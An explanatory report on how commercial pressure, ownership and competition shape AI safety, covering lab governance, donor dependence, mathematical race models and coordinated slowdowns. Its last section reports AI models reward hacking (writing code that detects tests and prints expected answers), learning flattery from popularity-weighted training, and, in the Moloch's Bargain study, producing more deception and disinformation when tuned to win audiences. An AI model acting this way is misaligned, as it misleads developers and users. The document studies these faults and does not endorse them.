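No leading developer publishes the share of its staff or computing power that goes to alignment. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+", and it described these employees' work as immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, but an outsider cannot tell whether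 a tenth or a third of them work on safety.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had been struggling for computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025 alone, so even if the company had kept its promise, 20% of the 2023 total would have been under 5% of what it had by the end of 2025.

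One difficulty is deciding what counts as spending on alignment. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment research and research that makes models more capable became almost impossible to tell apart at the leading laboratories. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers did much to develop the method, which also made models far more useful. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a small OpenAI model trained this way, to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI later used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the industry.

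The essay treats this as a failure of the alignment field. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had about the same effect without it. Either way, the history supports the claim that owners will pay for obedience, since customers buy models that follow instructions. It is less reassuring about faults that customers never see. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks, or only when it becomes capable enough to get away with it, may sell just as well as one that never misbehaves. Research on such faults has to compete for money with research that will soon improve the product.

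The *AI Safety Index* is the closest thing to a public measure of how much effort companies put into safety. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to early June 2026. The grades are informed opinion rather than financial accounts, because they depend partly on how much each company publishes, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The table shows the grades for the five best-equipped laboratories and who controls each one.

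| Laboratory | Overall grade | Existential safety | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Founders have a majority of votes; a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | A non-profit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Alphabet, whose founders hold extra votes |
| Meta | D+ | F | A founder with extra votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | F | F | Elon Musk, with about 85% of votes |

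"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control, and no company did well at it. The table doesn't support the idea that owners with more power are more careful, since Musk has the most control over his company and xAI has the lowest grade of the five. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's founders also have a majority of votes. Votes are also a poor measure of a stake in Olson's sense, because those founders own only about an eighth of the company.

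Other answers in the institute's survey show how little delay developers tolerate. OpenAI reported that outside experts finished testing its model only after large numbers of its own staff were using it. The longest continuous access it gave any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded the level of risk at which its own rules forbid release. Delaying a release for testing costs money. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and a company growing that fast puts some of its growth at risk if it holds back its best model for three months.

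Four of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have not offered to pause first, but they now say they would support a pause if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under rules everyone could verify.

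### A field that lives on a few fortunes

Some alignment research happens outside companies, at universities and independent organisations, which have relied for years on very few donors. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in late 2024 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another large donor. Both men were early investors in Anthropic.

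Governments spent almost nothing on alignment before 2023, and a handful of rich people who took an odd-sounding problem seriously kept the field going. If the same wealth had been spread over a million households, it is hard to see who would have paid for the work. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument that concentrated wealth undermines alignment.

The drawback of this arrangement is that one couple's preferences can shape a field. Todd noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, and researchers in those areas had few other funders. Dependence can also make people reluctant to criticise. *What just happened?* blames the alignment community's long silence about the leading companies on a fear of criticising powerful people, and its author admits voting down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI.

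The FTX Future Fund shows what can happen when such a donor turns out to be a fraud. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its charitable fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. This was a very large sum for a field used to small budgets, and researchers relied on it when they took jobs and signed leases.

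In November 2022, customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that about $8 billion was missing. FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some of the money already paid out also had to go back. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. The bankruptcy estate pursued the Center for AI Safety over $6.5 million, and the charity Effective Ventures agreed to repay nearly $27 million. When an honest donor goes broke, as many cryptocurrency investors did that year, nobody asks a laboratory to return money it has already spent on salaries. The fraud also damaged the reputations of Bankman-Fried's associates who had done nothing illegal.

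FTX had also put about $500 million into Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the stake as roughly 8% of the company and the proceeds of its sale in 2024 as $884 million, but that sum covered only about two-thirds of the stake. The estate sold the rest later that year. Customers' missing deposits had helped to fund one of the leading developers as well as to pay people outside it. A full 8% of Anthropic would have been worth about $88 billion at the company's offer price in November 2026, but FTX's original stake would have been worth less because Anthropic has since issued many more shares.

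The next generation of large donors will probably come from the AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research and is led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In March 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least the first $1 billion within a year. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If even a small part of this money reaches alignment researchers, funding will no longer be their main problem. But many of them would then rely on people whose wealth depends on the companies the researchers are supposed to check.

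### Do charters and trusts hold?

Several developers adopted unusual legal forms because their founders expected commercial pressure and wanted protection from it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with everything above that going to the non-profit. In the terms of the worked example, the cap limited G, so investors who had already reached it would gain nothing more from taking another risk.

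In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The episode shows that a board needs the support of the staff and the suppliers of computing power, even when it has full legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It doesn't show that a better-prepared board would have lost, because this one had explained its decision badly and a law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

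OpenAI then planned to free the business from the non-profit's control. Investors had an interest in speed, since a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. But OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and after months of negotiation it agreed to a more limited change. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, with a stake then worth $130 billion.

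So the charter held in part. The Foundation kept the right to appoint directors and became one of the richest charities in the world, but the cap on investors' returns disappeared. Public officials, who don't own shares in OpenAI, did much to preserve the parts that survived. Formal control also leaves executives room to make their own decisions. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group.

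Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's shift towards profit. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to SFist. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The time limit was three years for claiming that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for claiming that it had unjustly enriched itself.

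The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains that the questions about time limits came first on the verdict form, and the jury's answers to them made the remaining questions unnecessary. Musk announced an appeal, but by the autumn he had not been able to begin it because parts of the case remained open and the court had not yet issued an appealable judgment, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. His remaining claims are mostly about competition law, and the judge has sent the whole dispute to mediation.

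Musk was not an ideal defender of OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had once proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it. His company xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had quietly given up that status by May 2024, two months after he sued OpenAI.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its largest investors, Amazon and Google, each own more than $100 billion of its stock, but their shares normally carry no vote, so they cannot simply order the company to move faster. These protections are stronger than those OpenAI had in 2023.

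The founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, however, according to thezvi, who also thinks the trustees look more like a sound corporate board than a body focused on AI safety. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then matter much more, but for now Anthropic's caution depends mostly on the seven founders.

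Outsiders have few ways to enforce the mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and if the company is listed, those suing must together own about $2 million of its stock. Anthropic used the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but told investors that it could not promise to achieve that purpose.

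Anthropic has at times accepted a commercial loss on principle. In 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. But that dispute was about surveillance and weapons. The weakened pledges to pause are a closer test of whether legal form protects alignment. Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies, weakened theirs, but so did Anthropic, despite its trust, and OpenAI, despite its foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI did get the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*, but their legal forms may not be the cause, since people who already care about safety are more likely to choose such forms.

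A company has to pay its bills whatever its charter says. Anthropic has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to figures thezvi quotes. It must pay about $70 billion within a year for these and other commitments. The company has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a pause of several months. If the trust's directors wanted a pause of several years, they would have to find the money to pay for chips the company was hardly using.

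## Is AI safer with fewer developers or with more?

A developer that pauses alone must still pay its bills, and it may lose customers to a rival that builds a better model in the meantime. This competition is a race, because developers gain by finishing first and can speed up by taking less care. In most mathematical models of AI races, developers take more care when there are fewer of them. But reducing the prize can help about as much as reducing the number of developers, and the prize is very large in a society where one winner can take nearly everything. Concentration can therefore make a race safer by reducing the number of developers, or more dangerous by increasing what the winner gets.

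### Why an extra racer adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

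A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

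Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then chooses the same s and has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it 0.01 × s × e/μ. The cost is that, if the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which comes to 0.01/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

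s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each team wins half the time in a field of two and a fifth of the time in a field of five, but a given cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both. With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose complete safety (s = 1). Three teams choose s = 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk of disaster, and five choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20%.

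*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

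In the same model, the effect of rationing AI chips on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety that the risk can fall, so taking chips away from them could raise it. Extra resources make the race more dangerous when there are many firms.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic, has described this kind of pressure. In an opinion column for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa report that he said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. As the column presents it, a company can see the danger of going too fast and still conclude that it cannot slow down,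 because a competitor won't. This supports the assumption that rivalry affects how AI companies behave, but one person's testimony cannot show how much more careful they would be with two rivals instead of four.

### What a racing lab leaves out

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models the AI race during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, danger rises as the systems become more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up, so a slower lab knows more about how to control its models when it reaches each dangerous stage.

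In the main example, three racing labs each put half of their computing power into capability research. They cross the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three to get the best combined result for the labs, it would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The crossing would then take 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year leaves the risk at 47%.

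Gan traces the difference to two forces. One is a contest for commercial leadership. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize, so each lab wants to be early, but if all three arrive a year earlier, no lab's odds improve. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, yet each lab counts only the loss of its own business.

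Together these forces determine how large a cut in danger a lab demands before it will accept one more month of delay. For N labs, the required cut is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the labs' monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (a half, when there are three labs). Three racing labs demand a cut of about 8.3 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, of which the contest accounts for 7.5. Under the common rule, 0.25 is enough.

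The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. It stays at 81% with five because, with four, the labs have already moved all their computing power from serving customers to research. The contest between labs and the externality also strengthen each other. With three labs, the risk would be 12% without the contest and 33% without the externality, compared with 75% when both are present.

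Gan assumed most of these inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for research, and set the strength of competition in the model to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain.

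The case for delay depends on safety knowledge continuing to grow while capability research almost stops. Without that growth, a slower takeoff would only mean more months living with dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan gives each new lab its own full set of chips, which may affect how much danger extra labs add. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among the firms and still find that more firms mean more danger, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

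Gan's result on open source is harder to reconcile with the view that fewer developers are always safer. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Critics of hoarding therefore have a point, because labs in the model gain from racing only when they can keep their discoveries to themselves.

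Today's open-weight models fall well short of that ideal. They trail the leading models by months, and publishing a finished model doesn't reveal all the research behind it. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings too. The catastrophe in Gan's analysis is loss of control, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals could do with a powerful AI model anyone can download.

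### Should rivals know how far ahead they are?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams know more about one another. Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. The leader's margin limits the precautions it can take without losing the race, so its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. A leader with a capability of 1.5 and a rival at 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the runner-up is less desperate to win, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

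The table shows the average risk of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The middle column has an exception. Extra teams can make the race safer when ability counts for much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

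The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects that the danger comes from a sudden jump in payoffs. In a race like this one, a team that is even slightly ahead takes the whole prize. When everyone's position is public, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so it always seems worth making. Uncertainty makes the change in payoffs gradual, which is why ignorance looks so safe. A newsletter reviewer of the post argued that real races have few such jumps, because nobody knows who will win and latecomers can still earn a lot. That fits the AI industry so far, where the lead has changed often and customers pay for models that are not the best. The objection is weaker against the result about the number of teams, since that result also holds when nobody knows any team's capabilities and a small cut in safety adds only a small chance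 of winning.

According to the post, a developer deciding whether to cut safety should compare the proportional fall in its chance of a safe result with the proportional rise in its chance of winning. Suppose a cut lowers the chance of a safe result from 80% to 76%, a fall of 5%, and raises the chance of winning from 40% to 44%, a rise of 10%. The ratio is one half, so the cut is worthwhile only if the developer expects a rival's victory to be less than half as good as its own. A developer that thinks its rival is more careful may have no reason to cut safety. Founders who think their competitors are reckless will tend to race harder, even if they are wrong.

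Another reader replied that rewards that rise smoothly with a model's strength also create pressure, because a lab that shows a slightly stronger model gets more money and staff for the next round, and there may be hundreds of rounds.

When companies can respond to each other over many rounds, knowing what a rival is doing can make them safer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the best model is beyond what safety research can handle.

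Whether the firms slow down without government depends on how likely that disaster is. Let α measure how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks as its rival improves. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research. If it is above (1 − g) × α, they can keep to that pace, and constant racing by both firms cannot last. Between these limits, either pattern can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

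In one example, the hazard is 0.9, which falls in that middle range. Both firms would earn more if both slowed down. But a leader that slows while its rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too, so it races. Two firms that would both prefer to go slowly can therefore end up racing because neither expects the other to slow down. Faster safety research makes this less likely, since a higher g lowers both limits.

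In one version of the model, each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and races if the other speeds up. The threat of a race deters a firm only if its rival would notice it speeding up. AI companies already use models internally that outsiders have not seen. If a rival can't see a new model for six months, and firms doing safety research move at half their top speed, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the delay is too long, the threat no longer keeps the firms slow, and they race unless the hazard is high enough to restrain them anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and name METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

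In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can punish another for cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation of real companies, which release new models every few months and can change course. That is a good reason to prefer openness about capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and a pact among five would probably be harder to keep, because there would be more companies to watch and any of them could restart the race.

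Experiments with people also suggest that rivals react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

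The planned tests did not support the researchers' predictions. People facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later, unplanned analysis found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that finding was less consistent. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment did not test a shared catastrophe. It also never involved more than two players.

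*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with AI models as the players, in groups of up to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Neither experiment directly supports the claim that an extra racer makes everyone less careful.

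### The size of the prize

A race also becomes more dangerous when the winner stands to gain more. One proposal for shrinking the prize is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extreme profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. The other teams dislike the good causes that receive it to a degree d, where 0 means they value the donations as much as winning and 1 means they think the donations are as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies the enmity between teams by

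(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If the winner gives away half and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. A leader with a margin of 0.3 can then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. In the last column of the table, the risk with five teams falls from 67% to about 49%. In this example, removing two of the five teams instead would lower the risk slightly less, to 53%.

Similarly, in Gan's model with three labs, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, while removing one lab lowers it to 53%.

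These results weaken the simple argument that AI is safer with fewer developers. If the winner could expect to dominate the market for decades, every developer would have more reason to hurry, even if there were only a few. Laws that keep customers free to switch, or taxes on extreme profits, would narrow the gap between first and second place. Weak antitrust enforcement could therefore raise the stakes of the race while reducing the number of companies in it.

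The windfall clause has two practical weaknesses. The first is that every developer has to join, because any that stay out keep all their profits. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once all competitors have signed, and find that firms often gain by joining, particularly when the race is most dangerous. The second weakness, making sure that the winner pays, is harder to fix, because a company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, a milder limit of the same kind, ended in 2025 before it had redirected any enormous profits.

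The effect of a pledge to donate also depends on who chooses where the money goes. If rivals think the donations are as bad as a disaster (d = 1), the pledge changes nothing. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but that promise gives a competitor who distrusts their choice of causes no reason to race less hard.

### Faults that customers notice

All of these race models assume that safety slows a developer down and wins it no customers, which is often wrong for ordinary faults. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each mistake loses an agency money or reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training. Competition pushes them to spend more on it than would maximize the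 industry's total profits, because an agency with a safer chatbot takes business from its competitors.

In Tsoy's model, the supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety. It does not pay for accidents, and it profits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Because it receives only part of the benefit, it may spend too little, even though its work would make every agency's chatbot safer. More competition among agencies shrinks their profits, and when there are only a few of them, adding another can lower total investment in safety.

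Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result does not extend to them. Competition can improve safety that buyers can see, such as whether a chatbot states the refund rules correctly, while weakening safety that they can't see.

### One project or several

If rivalry between AI developers is the danger, the most drastic remedy is to merge them. Some proposals would combine all Western AGI development in a single project, probably with heavy US government involvement. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) set out what would change.

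The clearest benefit of a single project is that Western companies would stop racing each other. It would also give spies fewer targets, although a single theft could then expose everything. Each additional project also adds another chance for someone to make a fatal mistake. Gan tests a version of the model in which each lab adds its own fixed amount of risk. The labs don't always race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

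Combining US developers into a single project would have an uncertain effect on the race with China. Pooling chips and staff might give the United States a large enough lead to slow down safely, but it might also alarm the Chinese government into speeding up. A single project would not necessarily be faster either, since it could be more bureaucratic and would have fewer teams trying different ideas.

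The largest drawback of centralising AI development in a single project is that it would concentrate power. Customers would have no rival to switch to, and no competitor could expose the project's mistakes, when the technology may matter most. In work published by the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because of this risk, though they are very unsure.

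Race models cannot settle the question, because they leave out most of the harm to people outside the labs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome depends only on whether the winner's AI works, and nobody is worse off for having only one person to obey. Even Gan's common rule is meant to improve only the labs' combined payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else. A single project run in its owners' interest would stop racing, but it would also disregard those losses, so it could still accept a risk that the public would refuse.

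A race can also end without a merger. In Gan's model, the common rule provides its full benefit with three separate labs still in business. That makes a binding limit more attractive than a merger, provided someone can enforce it. Another possibility is a project that several governments control together, so that none of them holds all the power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how desirable that would be and what the best version might look like.

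### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A July statement signed by more than 1,300 people, most of whom work at the leading AI companies, had already urged the American government to back an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need.

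Companies ask for limits while spending billions to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that even a selfish company can want a limit that binds everyone, because it lets each company be more careful without falling behind. The same company may have good reason not to slow down first. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company slowing down alone, provided that it can convince its rivals that it will do so. A voluntary agreement on safety checks, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, doesn't limit speed.

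Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure progress. In late November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could also get round such a limit with more reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan's objection matters a good deal if Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden capabilities, because a company could in effect race in secret by improving its models in ways the agreed measure doesn't detect.

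Antitrust law is another obstacle. It exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact to delay better AI could look like such an agreement. Gan points out that American guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks there is a case for treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. It is reasonable to suspect such a pact of being anticompetitive, since the common rule in the model maximises the labs' joint profits, as a cartel would. The model leaves out customers, so it cannot show whether they would gain more from safety than they would lose from waiting. Companies that obeyed a limit set by law would face less antitrust risk than companies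 that agreed on one themselves.

Critics also argue that government limits would mainly protect today's leaders and their profits. Whether they would depends on what is limited. A rule that fixes every company's research effort, as Gan's does, keeps the companies in the same order, so a newcomer can never catch up. A ceiling on how capable any model may be lets companies below it keep improving. When Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace successfully, the leader waits while the follower goes at full speed until the two are level. It would therefore be hard to argue that a ceiling mainly protects the leaders if it leaves small companies free to catch up. The criticism would be fair for a licence that only the largest companies could afford.

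## Do developers' incentives show up in how AI models behave?

Commercial pressure can affect how an AI model behaves as well as when it is released. Developers choose what to measure, what to reward in training and which version to release, and business aims can influence each of these choices.

### From a business aim to a model's behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how models are usually trained. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

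The weights given to accuracy and popularity in training can change which answers a model learns to give. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering and slightly wrong one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody told it to.

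Before a release, OpenAI also gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some of the staff, used to judging their work by its research value, saw no reason to care about usage. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A company that picks the version with the most returning users will favour habit-forming models even if it never rewards habit-forming answers in training.

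No score captures exactly what a developer wants, so a model can score well without properly doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model told to write a program that passes certain tests may write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. That is a failure of direct alignment, since the developer wanted a program that works. Flattery that earns good ratings is a similar fault, except that the company may welcome the extra use it brings.

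### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and given a different biography, commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict each audience member's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new examples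 of each task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

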